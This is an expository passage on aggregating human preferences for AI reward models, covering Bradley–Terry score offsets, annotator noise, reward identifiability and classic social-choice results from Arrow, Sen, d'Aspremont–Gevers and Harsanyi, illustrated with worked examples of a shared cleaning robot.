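Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine such models into an *ensemble*, a group whose joint score is harder to exploit than any single model's. Their options for the joint score included the mean, the median and the minimum, but with the last two, the ranking of answers can depend on each model's per-prompt offset. Suppose one model scores answers y and z at 1.5 and −1.5 and another scores them at −0.5 and 0.5. The minimum is −0.5 for y and −1.5 for z, so y ranks higher. If the first model's offset were 10 higher, its scores would be 11.5 and 8.5, and its predictions would be the same. But both minimums would then come from the second model, and z would rank higher. The mean avoids this problem because the extra 10 raises it by 5 for both answers.

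To fix this, they added a small penalty on the square of r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻), which pulls the two scores in every pair towards equal size and opposite sign. Two scores that differ by 3 then end up at about 1.5 and −1.5. This makes the offsets of different models agree, but only by convention, since a pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones both end up centred on zero.

Offsets also matter when engineers want one model to have several properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and train a reward model for each. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, objected to the usual practice of adding the raw scores, because a very high score on one property can make up for a poor score on another. They replaced each score with

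u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)),

where y_ref is a reference answer to the same prompt. Subtracting the reference score removes the offset C(x), which any curved transformation would otherwise distort. What remains is the logarithm of the probability that a rater prefers y to the reference. Adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, so if the judgments on different properties are independent given the prompt and the answer, the sum is the log probability that y beats its reference on every property.

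In their example, one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both properties, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The raw sums are equal, at 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39 logits for the first answer and −0.20 + 4.60 = 4.39 for the second. The transformed sum favours the first, which beats the reference on both properties with probability 0.81, against 0.45 for the second. In the experiments, the reference for harmlessness was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that", and the reference for helpfulness was the estimated score that only the top 15% of the original model's answers exceed. The transformed sum improved the two properties together more than the raw sum did, at every strength of the penalty that keeps a tuned model close to its starting point.

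In later tools, correcting the offset is optional. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a widely used training library, describes the penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues, which is off by default. It mentions subtracting a model's average score as the more common approach, although a single average cannot remove a different constant for each prompt. Some training methods need no separate correction. One of the library's examples has the model write 16 answers to each prompt and scores each answer relative to that group, so anything the whole group shares cancels out.

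A more direct remedy is to collect absolute judgments as well. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that Bradley–Terry scores give no threshold for an acceptable answer, and adds labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to tie scores to quality levels. Across four model sizes, the labels changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points. One would expect a small effect if the benchmarks mostly test which answer to a given prompt is better, because offsets don't affect that comparison.

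### Rankings, noisy choices and lotteries

Offsets leave gaps intact, and a sum over a fixed group of people needs only gaps. How much comparisons reveal about the size of a gap depends on how people make mistakes. For comparisons between courses of events, Skalse and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula with an explicit inverse temperature:

P(first over second) = σ(β[G₁ − G₂]),

where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns. The cleaning robot's plans had returns of 8 for cleaning the kitchen, 7 for mopping the hall and 2 for stopping at once. A person with a known β of 0.5 reveals the gaps of 1 and 6 by picking cleaning over mopping 62% of the time and over stopping 95% of the time.

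A person who never makes mistakes picks cleaning every time in both cases. Those choices reveal only the order, and returns of 8, 3 and 2 would fit them equally well. The difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the robot must choose between mopping and a trip to the kitchen that leads to cleaning 80% of the time and otherwise gives a return of 2. The trip is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 on average, so the robot should mop if mopping is worth 7 and go to the kitchen if mopping is worth 3. Unlike the other common kinds of data, error-free rankings may therefore not be enough to determine even one agent's best policy in the environment where the observer collected them.

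| Comparisons | What unlimited data leave open |
|---|---|
| Noisy, β known, between fragments of any length | Rewards for steps that cannot occur |
| Noisy, β known, between whole courses of events | Potential shaping with an equal potential in all start states, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Error-free, between whole courses of events | All of the row above, positive scaling, and possibly more |
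| Between lotteries over whole courses of events | Potential shaping with an equal potential in all start states, positive scaling, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |

The top row leaves little about the reward undetermined because it allows some strange questions. An annotator might have to say whether a single step, such as entering the kitchen, is better than an empty clip. With a reward of −1 and β = 0.5, the annotator picks the step 38% of the time, and that rate fixes both the zero point and the size of the reward. People probably could not answer such questions reliably.

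Skalse and colleagues stress that noisy choices reveal the sizes of reward differences only because of the exact form of the noise, and only in the limit where the observer knows every choice probability. If annotators instead pressed the wrong button 5% of the time regardless of the difference in reward, their choices would again reveal only the order of the options.

The two noisy rows also assume that β is known. If it is unknown, the comparisons in both rows also leave positive scaling undetermined, as demonstrations did. For whole courses of events, the remaining ambiguity is then exactly the same as with lotteries.

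### One number for noise and stakes

The formula for noisy choices contains only the product of β and the difference in reward between the two options. Standard reward modelling leaves β out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, and Sun and colleagues note that the size of the noise "can be further absorbed in the utility values". The difference between two of the resulting scores therefore measures how far apart the options are relative to the noise in the person's choices.

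Xing expresses the same fact in terms of *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely data can pin down unknown quantities. Let Δ be the utility gap and q the probability of picking y. The information that one choice carries about Δ and β together is the matrix

q(1 − q) × [β², βΔ; βΔ, Δ²],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Its determinant is proportional to β²Δ² − (βΔ)² = 0. A matrix with a zero determinant has a direction in which the data carry no information, and here it is the direction in which β rises and Δ falls so that their product stays the same. More choices of the same kind multiply the matrix by a larger number, but the determinant stays at zero.

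Suppose Carol and Dan each judge the same two answers many times. Carol picks y over z 73% of the time, a gap of 1 logit. Dan picks z over y 95% of the time, a gap of 2.94 logits. Adding their Bradley–Terry scores puts z ahead by 1.94 logits. These scores assume β = 1 for both people, but other values of β fit their choices just as well.

| Interpretation | Carol's β | Carol's gap in favour of y | Dan's β | Dan's gap in favour of z | Higher sum |
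|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally noisy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.94 | z, by 1.94 |
| Equal stakes | 1 | 1 | 2.94 | 1 | Tie |
| Carol has more at stake | 0.25 | 4 | 2.94 | 1 | y, by 3 |

The sum favours y whenever Dan's β is more than 2.94 times Carol's. Ratios that large occur, at least in tasks where the true gap is known. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the difference between the bars was the same for everyone. The log odds per step of difference ranged from 0.45 for the least consistent participant to 2.70 for the most consistent, a factor of six. Judging angles is not the same as having preferences, and most pairs of participants were closer together than these two, but the experiment does not support the idea that people share one β.

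Dan's influence is also hard to measure. If he picked z 99% of the time, his gap would be 4.6 logits, and at 99.9% it would be 6.9. Making nine fewer slips in a thousand choices would therefore raise his weight in the sum by half. An annotator who never wavered would have an infinite gap and would decide every sum alone, unless the training method limited how large scores can get.

Wang and colleagues' transformation limits this effect but does not remove it. Suppose we apply it to people instead of properties. With z as the reference, y satisfies both Carol and Dan with probability 0.73 × 0.05, or about 4%, while z gets 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. With y as the reference, z gets 0.27 × 0.95, or about 26%, and y gets 25%. So z wins by a wide margin when z is the reference and by a tiny one when y is. The probabilities still depend on how consistently each person chooses.

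### The case for equal noise as the common unit

Treating everyone as equally noisy has a long history as a deliberate proposal. Nineteenth-century psychologists found that people fail to notice small changes in weight, brightness and other stimuli. They called the smallest change that a person detects with a set probability, typically 75%, the *just-noticeable difference*. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested using it as a unit of pleasure: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable."

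In the Bradley–Terry model, a person picks the better option 75% of the time when β times the utility gap between the options is log 3, or about 1.1. That gap, 1.1/β in the person's own utility, is one just-noticeable difference. Counting every such difference equally when adding utilities across people has the same effect as setting everyone's β to the same value. By this measure, Carol's preference for y is 0.9 just-noticeable differences and Dan's preference for z is 2.7.

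Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz proposed in 1952 that a step from one level a person can distinguish to the next should have the same ethical weight for everyone. Later authors derived the rule from simpler premises. The most recent derivation is by Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*. They build on a model that Duncan Luce introduced in 1956, with the example of a cup of coffee. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar, yet enough grains, added one at a time, make a difference that most people care about. In Luce's model, person i therefore prefers x to y only if

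uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) > δᵢ,

where δᵢ is the person's threshold, and treats smaller differences as no difference. The number of thresholds between two options is then almost fixed by the person's choices, even without any lotteries.

Argenziano and Gilboa add one axiom, *Consistency*. If only person i's goods change and everyone else's stay exactly the same, society prefers the change if and only if person i does. Suppose Carol's situation improves by exactly one threshold, so that any further improvement would tip her into a preference. By Consistency, society must be at its own tipping point too, which means that social welfare has risen by exactly society's threshold δ₀. The same reasoning applies to Dan. One threshold of Carol's and one of Dan's therefore add the same amount, and across outcomes that lie whole thresholds apart, social welfare equals

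c + Σᵢ (δ₀/δᵢ)·uᵢ.

Each person's weight is inversely proportional to that person's threshold. This result depends mostly on the "only if" half of the axiom. If society only had to agree with every preference Carol expresses, it could give her utility twice the weight and care about improvements she cannot detect.

The proposal is attractive because it gets a unit from choices alone, without an outside observer who compares people. It also matches some common intuitions about fairness. An extra 100 metres from the parking space to the door is very noticeable to a disabled driver and may go unnoticed by a healthy one. A hundred dollars is more noticeable to a poor person than to a rich one. The proposal compares only gains and losses, and a sum requires no other comparison.

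Yew-Kwang Ng reached the same rule in 1975 from a different axiom, which requires society to prefer x to y if at least about half of the people prefer x and nobody prefers y. Argenziano and Gilboa object that this permits taking a cent from one person, who does not notice, to give another a noticeable benefit, which feels like deception. In a reply, Ng points out that their own formula, when applied, approves of the same transfer. Ng also argues that "weighted" and "unweighted" utilitarianism are two names for the same result here, because the weights disappear if we measure everyone's utility in thresholds from the start.

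Ng's more serious point is that the Consistency axiom assumes one person's goods can change while everyone else is unaffected, which excludes public goods, altruism and envy. A policy that acts for a whole group is closer to a public good, since any change to it affects everyone. Ng suggests holding other people's utility constant instead of their goods, but then ordinary consumer choices are not enough to apply the axiom. Ng adds that even for private goods, market data are usually too coarse to reveal thresholds, so finding them would take experiments.

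These arguments leave intact the finding that choices cannot separate β from the utility gap. Choices show how many thresholds each person's gain spans, but it is an ethical premise that a threshold should count the same for everyone. Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

### Other reasons why people choose consistently

The premise is most plausible when consistency reflects how much something matters to a person, but it often reflects something else, such as expertise. Argenziano and Gilboa describe sharing an excellent bottle of wine and an ordinary one between a connoisseur, who notices many differences between the wines, and a novice, who notices hardly any. Counting thresholds gives the better bottle to the connoisseur, who may have acquired the skill by being rich enough to drink good wine. They answer that tastes develop, so over several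 periods it can be better to give the novice some of the good wine so that both can appreciate it later. This softens the conclusion for pleasures that people can learn, but in a single decision the connoisseur still counts as having more at stake.

Attention has a similar effect. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those that are hard because the important difference is easy to miss. A fluent answer may contain a subtle error with serious consequences. If hurried annotators split almost evenly between that answer and one without the error, the Bradley–Terry model assigns the two nearly equal rewards, as if the error hardly mattered. In Xing's model, β varies between pairs with the annotator's attention, and a separate term captures habits such as favouring a familiar format. Comparisons alone are not enough to separate these influences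 from the reward.

If β varies between pairs, even the inferred order can be wrong. Xing gives an example with three items whose true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. An annotator prefers A to B and A to C with small log odds ε, but prefers B to C with log odds 5ε because that difference is easy to see. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the log odds for A over B and B over C would imply 6ε for A over C, not ε, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons. The best fit gives scores of about 2.7ε for A, 3.3ε for B and 0 for C, which ranks B above A even though the majority preference is correct for every pair. Rescaling the scores cannot fix the order, because there is no single β to correct for.

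Xing looked for the same kind of mismatch in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models. The part of the log odds that no set of scores can represent made up 4.2% of the total, compared with 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). The effect is statistically clear but small, and attention may not be the cause, because pooling votes from different people and prompts can also produce it.

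Choice rates also depend on how obvious a difference is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the answers differ only by a glaring spelling error. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Annotators would pick the better answer almost every time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. The argument is about how a single developer should trade off one prompt against another, but it also applies to adding scores across people. If Dan's 95% comes from a typo and Carol's 73% from a medical error that is hard to spot, adding their scores favours fixing the typo.

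Under the model, choice frequencies could in principle still distinguish the two errors. If the spelling error were worth 7 logits and the medical error 14, an annotator would choose wrongly about once in 1,100 judgments for the spelling error and once in 1.2 million for the medical error. In practice, clicking the wrong button even once in a thousand judgments would hide this difference. Whitfill and Slocum note that real datasets typically contain only one comparison for each pair, so nobody observes these frequencies anyway. They also found that Bradley–Terry scores were a poor guide to what annotators said they would pay for the better answer.

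Researchers who collect judgments from crowds use the same parameter for yet another purpose. In the model of Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, annotator u prefers item i to item j with probability

F(γᵤ(sᵢ − sⱼ)),

where F can be the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with γᵤ in place of β. One of their examples is couriers judging how hard delivery routes are. The scores s describe the routes and are the same for every courier, while γᵤ measures how reliable each courier is. Because everyone judges the same gaps, the data do reveal how the γ of one courier compares with that of another, once a convention such as an average γ of 1 fixes the overall scale. The shared scores play the part of the ice and the boiling water for the two thermometers.

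Suppose Carol chose z 73% of the time and Dan chose it 95% of the time. The crowdsourcing model would give them the same gap and make Dan 2.94 times as reliable. A sum that assumes equal noise would give them the same reliability and make Dan's gap 2.94 times as large. When they disagree, as in the original example, the crowdsourcing model cannot fit both of them. If each made the same number of choices on that one pair, the model's best fit puts z ahead and has Carol choosing at random.

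## Which ambiguities change the sum, and what theorems follow

Suppose a planner infers a reward function Rᵢ for each of several people who live in the same environment. Noisy choices with an unknown β fit many other reward functions equally well. Each person's true reward may differ from the inferred one by a positive scale cᵢ and a potential Φᵢ:

Rᵢ′(s, a, s′) = cᵢRᵢ(s, a, s′) + γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s).

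If everyone has the same discount factor γ, the new rewards add up to

Σᵢ Rᵢ′ = Σᵢ cᵢRᵢ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ = Σᵢ Φᵢ.

The separate potentials merge into one, so the new total is a potential shaping of the weighted total Σᵢ cᵢRᵢ. Let Jᵢ(π) be the expected return of policy π under Rᵢ. The expected total return is then

J′(π) = Σᵢ cᵢJᵢ(π) − E[Φ(s₀)],

where E averages over the possible start states s₀. The policy has no influence on the last term, so the potentials cannot change how any two policies rank. The scales cᵢ stay in the formula as weights. Only their ratios matter, so n people leave n − 1 unknown numbers.

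The other ambiguities don't matter either. In an endless task, adding a constant to someone's reward is a form of shaping. S′-redistribution leaves each person's expected rewards unchanged, so their sum is unchanged too.

For example, suppose Ann and Bob share the cleaning robot. It can stop at once (A), mop the hall (B), or enter the kitchen and clean it (C). As in the original example, the returns for A, B and C are 1, 0.6 and 0 for Ann, and 0, 0.5 and 1 for Bob. Bob's return of 1 for C is the sum of 0.1 for entering the kitchen and 0.9 for cleaning it a step later (a reward of 1 times the discount factor of 0.9). The shaped rows use the same potential as before: 5 for the hall, 20 for the kitchen and 0 at the end.

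| Bob's reward | Bob's returns for A, B, C | Sum for A | Sum for B | Sum for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | B |
| Shaped | −5, −4.5, −4 | −4 | −3.9 | −4 | B |
| Tripled | 0, 1.5, 3 | 1 | 2.1 | 3 | C |
| Tripled, then shaped | −5, −3.5, −2 | −4 | −2.9 | −2 | C |

### Which compromises the data still rule out

Without the weights, the planner can still reject every policy that is not Pareto-optimal. This requires only each person's ranking of policies, which the planner can identify from noisy choices even when β is unknown.

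Any policy that maximises a weighted sum of people's expected returns, with positive weights, is Pareto-optimal, because a policy that was better for someone and worse for nobody would have a higher sum. In a finite environment, every Pareto-optimal policy also maximises such a sum for some positive weights. This follows because the planner can randomise between policies, so the attainable combinations of expected returns form a convex region with flat sides. Rescaling one person's reward stretches this region along one axis, but the same policies remain Pareto-optimal.

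Suppose the robot could also vacuum the carpet, which is worth 0.25 to Ann and 0.6 to Bob. None of the other three plans is better than vacuuming for both of them, but both would prefer a coin toss between mopping and cleaning the kitchen, which is worth 0.3 to Ann and 0.75 to Bob. If we multiply Bob's returns by k and add them to Ann's, vacuuming's total is at least as high as mopping's only when k is at least 3.5, and at least as high as the kitchen's only when k is at most 0.625, so vacuuming never has the highest total. Stopping, mopping and cleaning the kitchen each have the highest total for some k, and the data give no reason to choose among these three plans.

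Optimal behaviour reveals much less. A planner who sees only that Ann would stop the robot and Bob would send it to the kitchen knows each person's favourite plan, but not how much either of them values mopping. Mopping might be worth 0.9 to each, making it an obvious compromise, or −5 to each, making it the worst plan for both. Skalse and Abate proved that in every environment, except those with a single state and two actions, some pair of reward functions has the same optimal policies but ranks the other policies differently. Optimal behaviour is enough when one policy is best for everybody, since that policy has the highest weighted sum whatever the weights.

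Error-free comparisons fall in between. They would show that mopping is both Ann's and Bob's second choice among A, B and C, but not whether both prefer a coin toss to vacuuming, because that depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards.

### When offsets and potentials do matter

The potentials cancelled because the planner added returns for the same people, in the same environment, with one discount factor. If any of these conditions fails, the potentials can affect the result.

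Maximin picks the plan that is best for the worst-off person, so it requires comparing levels of return between people. Potential shaping shifts these levels by an amount that depends on the potential of the start state. Bob's shaped returns of −5, −4.5 and −4 are below Ann's under every plan, so maximin picks his best plan, the kitchen, instead of mopping.

Unequal discount factors cause trouble because shaping cancels only at the discount factor in its own formula. Suppose Bob discounts at 0.5, but the planner adds the rewards step by step and discounts the total at 0.9. Bob's behaviour leaves terms of the form 0.5Φ(s′) − Φ(s) open. At the planner's discount factor, they change the return by

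−Φ(s₀) + (0.5 − 0.9)·[Φ(s₁) + 0.9Φ(s₂) + …].

With the same potential as before, every plan loses 5 and the kitchen plan loses another 0.4 × 20 = 8. The planner can avoid this by computing each person's return at that person's own discount factor before adding the returns. But if Ann discounts at 0.9, Bob's weight relative to hers is multiplied by 5/9 at every step, so the plan that is best today may no longer look best to a planner who starts afresh tomorrow.

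Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which option wins when episodes differ in length, because shaping cancels fully only if the task never ends or the potential is zero where it ends. If annotators compare only clips of equal length, adding 1 to Bob's reward at every step fits their choices just as well. Stopping and mopping take one step each and gain 1, while the kitchen takes two steps and gains 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The sums become 2 for stopping, 2.1 for mopping and 2.9 for the kitchen, so the kitchen wins instead of mopping.

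The same happens when the number of people varies. If one plan serves two people with a return of 5 each and another serves three people with a return of 3 each, the totals are 10 and 9. Raising everyone's return by 2 makes the totals 14 and 15.

S′-redistribution matters when the dynamics change. Suppose the kitchen door opens 80% of the time and a trip to the kitchen, treated as a single step, is worth 1 to Bob on average. He may get 1 whether or not the door opens, or 3 when it opens and −7 when it doesn't. If someone repairs the door so that it always opens, the trip is worth 1 to him under the first reward and 3 under the second. Ann gets 0 from the trip, so its total is below mopping's 1.1 under the first reward and above it under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that, whatever expected value we choose for a state and action whose transition probabilities change, some reward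 that fits the old behaviour has that value under the new probabilities.

Assuming that rewards depend only on the state and action reduces this ambiguity but does not remove it. The shaping term then includes the average of Φ(s′) under the old transition probabilities, which is the wrong average in the new environment.

For a language model, the prompt is the start state and the answer is the only step. The constant C(x) that comparisons leave open for each prompt is therefore the potential of the start state with its sign reversed. This constant can matter when a planner must choose between prompts. Suppose there is time to answer only one question, and the best answers score 3 for Ann's question and 1 for Bob's. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to Bob's question fits the comparisons equally well, but it puts his question first. If both questions already have an answer and there is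 time to improve only one, the planner needs only the difference in score between the old and new answers to each question, and the constant cancels in that difference.

### Information as a limit on the rule

Social choice theory approaches the question from the other direction, starting with the information a planner has and asking which rules for combining utilities use only that information. Its main tool is the *social welfare functional*, a rule that takes everyone's utility functions and returns one ranking of the options. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1976) compares five sets of axioms for such rules, which differ mainly in what the planner knows about the utilities.

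An *invariance condition* expresses what the planner knows about the utilities by listing the changes to them that must not alter the group's ranking. When the planner knows less, the list is longer and fewer rules satisfy the condition.

| Assumption | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Does the sum pass? | Does maximin pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-comparability | aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, with a separate aᵢ and bᵢ for each person | No | No |
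| Unit comparability | a·uᵢ + bᵢ, with the same a for everyone | Yes | No |
| Full comparability | a·uᵢ + b, with the same a and b for everyone | Yes | Yes |

Returns inferred separately for each person, with an unknown β, belong in the top row, but engineers often treat them as if they belonged in a lower one. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, point to a common measure of what a system loses when its users act selfishly. It divides the highest possible total payoff by the lowest total at an equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own action. In their two-player example, the ratio is 6/4. Tripling one player's payoffs does not change the equilibrium, but the ratio becomes 13/8 and a different outcome now has the highest total. If a designer set tolls to minimise this ratio, the tolls would therefore depend on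 an arbitrary choice of units.

### Arrow's dictator survives cardinal utilities

In 1951 Arrow proved that, with at least three options and finitely many people, any rule for combining individual rankings that meets three conditions has a dictator, a person whose strict preferences always become the group's. First, the rule must accept any combination of individual rankings and return a complete and consistent ranking for the group. Second, if everyone prefers x to y, the group must too. Third, the group's ranking of x and y may depend only on how each person ranks those two, a condition called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

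Utilities from lotteries contain more information than rankings, but Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that they do not avoid this result if they are non-comparable between people. When the rule ranks x against y, independence lets it use only each person's utilities for those two options. Suppose Ann's utilities are 1 for A and 0.6 for B. Multiplying them by 250 and subtracting 150 gives 100 and 0. A positive affine transformation can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. The group's ranking must stay the same under all these transformations, so it can depend only on the order of each person's two utilities. The extra information in Ann's utilities lies in ratios of differences, and a ratio of two different differences requires at least three options.

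The problem is now the one Arrow solved. Call a group of people decisive if the whole society prefers x to y whenever all its members do, for any x and y. The whole population is decisive by the unanimity condition. Split a decisive group into two parts, L and M, and suppose their preferences are as follows:

- L ranks x over y over z.
- M ranks z over x over y.
- Everyone else ranks y over z over x.

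L and M both prefer x to y, so society does too. If society also prefers x to z, L has prevailed over everyone else. Otherwise society ranks z at least as high as x, and therefore above y, so M has prevailed over everyone else. A further step of the proof shows that a group that prevails alone on one pair is decisive on every pair, so either L or M is decisive. Repeatedly splitting the decisive group in this way ends with a single person.

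Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler reached a similar result in 1977 for rules that must produce a cardinal utility for society, not only a ranking. Their independence condition lets a rule use ratios of utility differences among the options being compared, but they also assume that small changes in people's utilities have small effects on society's.

Adding inferred rewards avoids a dictator only by violating the invariance condition, so the ranking depends on the units the learning algorithm happens to use. Keeping invariance requires giving up another condition. We could let other options influence the comparison of x and y, for example by rescaling each reward to a common range using its lowest and highest values, or leave some pairs of options unranked.

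### With common units, the sum follows

Unit comparability changes the result. Suppose the rule meets Arrow's conditions on inputs, consistency and independence. Suppose also that a change that benefits someone and harms nobody counts as an improvement, that if everyone is indifferent between two options, society must be too, and that swapping two people's names makes no difference. If the ranking also does not depend on anyone's zero point, it must be the ranking by total utility. D'Aspremont and Gevers established this characterisation of utilitarianism.

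The proof first shows that the ranking depends only on the list of utilities that each option gives people, a property economists call *welfarism*. *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem* discusses a version for rules that meet only Arrow's weaker unanimity condition. That version needs a continuity assumption and guarantees only that an option with a higher value is socially preferred.

The rest takes a few lines. Let Ann and Bob have comparable units, and compare A, which gives them (1, 0), with B, which gives them (0.6, 0.5). The totals are 1 and 1.1. Give each of them an extra 0.05 under A, so that the totals are equal:

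1. The lists are now (1.05, 0.05) and (0.6, 0.5). Names don't matter, so we may write each list in ascending order, as (0.05, 1.05) and (0.5, 0.6).
2. Zero points don't matter, so we may subtract 0.05 from the entry on the left in both lists and 0.6 from the entry on the right. This leaves (0, 0.45) and (0.45, 0).
3. These differ only by a swap of names, so society is indifferent between them.

B is therefore exactly as good as a version of A in which both people are better off, so B is better than A. The same steps work for any two lists, though they must be repeated if there are more people.

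The proof relies on being able to shift each person's zero point separately, not on the common multiplier a. These separate shifts rule out any comparison of who is better off than whom. Full comparability does not allow them, so rules such as maximin become possible. Without a common unit, Ann's and Bob's multipliers could also vary separately, the sum would fail the invariance condition, and Sen's result would apply.

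The theorem specifies what a planner should do with comparable units but not how to obtain them. Caradonna and Raines try to solve this second problem.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Harsanyi took a different route in 1955, starting from a single set of preferences over lotteries with known odds. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, state the result as follows. Suppose each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, society's preferences do too, and society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. If vᵢ is any lottery utility for person i and v is any lottery utility for society, then

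v = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ + b

for some numbers aᵢ and b. If society must also prefer a lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody, the aᵢ can all be positive.

The proof starts from the fact that two lotteries must have the same social value if each person's expected utility is the same under both. Social value therefore depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between lotteries p and q, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values for p and q, and so is society's. With other odds, both are averages weighted by those odds. A function that preserves averages in this way must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

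The theorem applies directly to rewards. A machine that maximises the expected return of some reward function for the group, and respects people's unanimous judgments about lotteries, must be maximising a weighted sum of their returns. But the weights have no meaning of their own, because

aᵢvᵢ = (aᵢ/k)·(k·vᵢ)

for any positive k. The same was true of the weights in the machine that served two principals. Any positive weights satisfy Harsanyi's conditions, so he leaves Ann and Bob with the same three candidates as Pareto-optimality did.

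The weights are not always unique, even after someone has chosen the scales. Fleurbaey and Mongin show that they are unique exactly when no person's utility equals a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. If Carol has the same preferences as Ann, we can't tell from society's choices how their combined weight divides between them. The theorem also covers only one set of preferences at a time, so the weights could change if Bob's tastes did. Mongin (1994) proved a version for rules that must handle every possible set of utility functions, which makes the result easier to compare with theorems like that of d'Aspremont and Gevers.

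Another objection concerns fairness. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that society's preferences should not always satisfy the expected utility axioms. Suppose a single good can go to Ann or to Bob, and society is indifferent between these outcomes. The axioms then require society to be indifferent between giving the good to Ann and tossing a coin for it, even though only the coin toss gives Bob a chance.

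Giving up the axiom has a surprising side effect. Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, showed that society's choices can then reveal both the weights and the relative scales. One of the examples ranks options by

(1 − θ)·(lowest utility) + θ·(average utility),

with θ between 0 and 1. With two people and θ = 0.5, the worse-off person has a weight of 0.75 and the better-off person 0.25. An observer can see where society's willingness to trade Ann's gains for Bob's suddenly changes, and at that point society must regard the two as equally well off. Several such points fix the common scale. The method fails only at θ = 1, where the rule is the plain average and the weights never change.

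This helps an outsider find out how an existing institution compares people, but it doesn't help a planner who hasn't yet settled on a comparison, because the choices reveal only comparisons that society has already made.

### Whether lottery utilities measure well-being

Sen raised a separate objection, which John Weymark later formalized. Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham wanted to add up well-being, whereas lottery utilities represent choices under risk. Sen complained that Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" whose sum was social welfare. A person's well-being and lottery utility might rank outcomes identically and still differ in the sizes of the gaps between outcomes.

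Suppose Ann's and Bob's well-being is the square of their lottery utility. Ann's well-being is then 1 under A, 0.36 under B and 0 under C, and Bob's is 0, 0.25 and 1. Total well-being is 1 for A, 0.61 for B and 1 for C, so B has the highest total lottery utility but the lowest total well-being. A society that follows Harsanyi's formula would maximise the sum of the square roots of well-being, which gives extra weight to gains for people who have little well-being.

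Weymark added that expected utility theory starts only from preference rankings. The axioms do not make the usual utility function a truer measure than its square, although the usual function is far more convenient. On this view, the sum in Harsanyi's theorem comes from a convention for representing preferences.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves accepts the objection about weights: Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum, because utilities that come from each person's separate ranking include no standard for comparing people. But Greaves rejects the objection about well-being. Before decision theory, words such as "well-being" probably did not refer to one exact scale, even for a single person. People could say that A was better for Ann than B, but they had no agreed way to say how much better. If so, Harsanyi could not have confused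 lottery utility with a precise older quantity, because there was none. Using lotteries to fill the gap was then a legitimate proposal, and the dispute is largely about what "well-being" means.

Harsanyi himself replied that if society's choices maximise a sum of lottery utilities, refusing to call those utilities welfare merely hides the fact that the choices are utilitarian. Greaves concedes that this reply misses Sen's point.

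Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen by supplying the independent concept he asked for. They assume a classical utilitarian who already has comparable measures of well-being wᵢ and ranks certain outcomes by their sum. These measures need only agree with each person's ranking of outcomes. The crucial assumption is that the utilitarian's ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. By Harsanyi's theorem, some increasing function f of total well-being then equals a weighted sum of lottery utilities. Each lottery utility, multiplied by its weight, is in turn some increasing function fᵢ of that person's well-being, so

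f(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) = f₁(w₁) + f₂(w₂) + … + fₙ(wₙ).

If one unit of well-being moves from Bob to Ann, the total on the left stays the same, so Ann's term must rise by exactly as much as Bob's falls, whatever their starting levels. If outcomes vary continuously and people's interests are diverse enough, every fᵢ must therefore be a straight line with the same slope. Lottery utility and well-being then differ only by a positive affine transformation.

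The squares show what the assumption excludes. Outcomes with well-being (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) have the same total, so the classical utilitarian is indifferent between them. The lottery utilities are the square roots, (1, 0), (0, 1) and about (0.71, 0.71). A weighted sum of these utilities ranks the two unequal outcomes equally only if the weights are equal, but with weights of 1 the even split totals about 1.41 and the other two total 1. This utilitarian therefore can't meet Harsanyi's conditions for lotteries.

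Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that someone who believes in the squares can still reject those conditions, as Diamond did for his own reasons. They derive only a weighted sum for other observers who satisfy Harsanyi's conditions. Their common slope ties Ann's lottery utilities to Bob's only because they assumed at the start that well-being is comparable.

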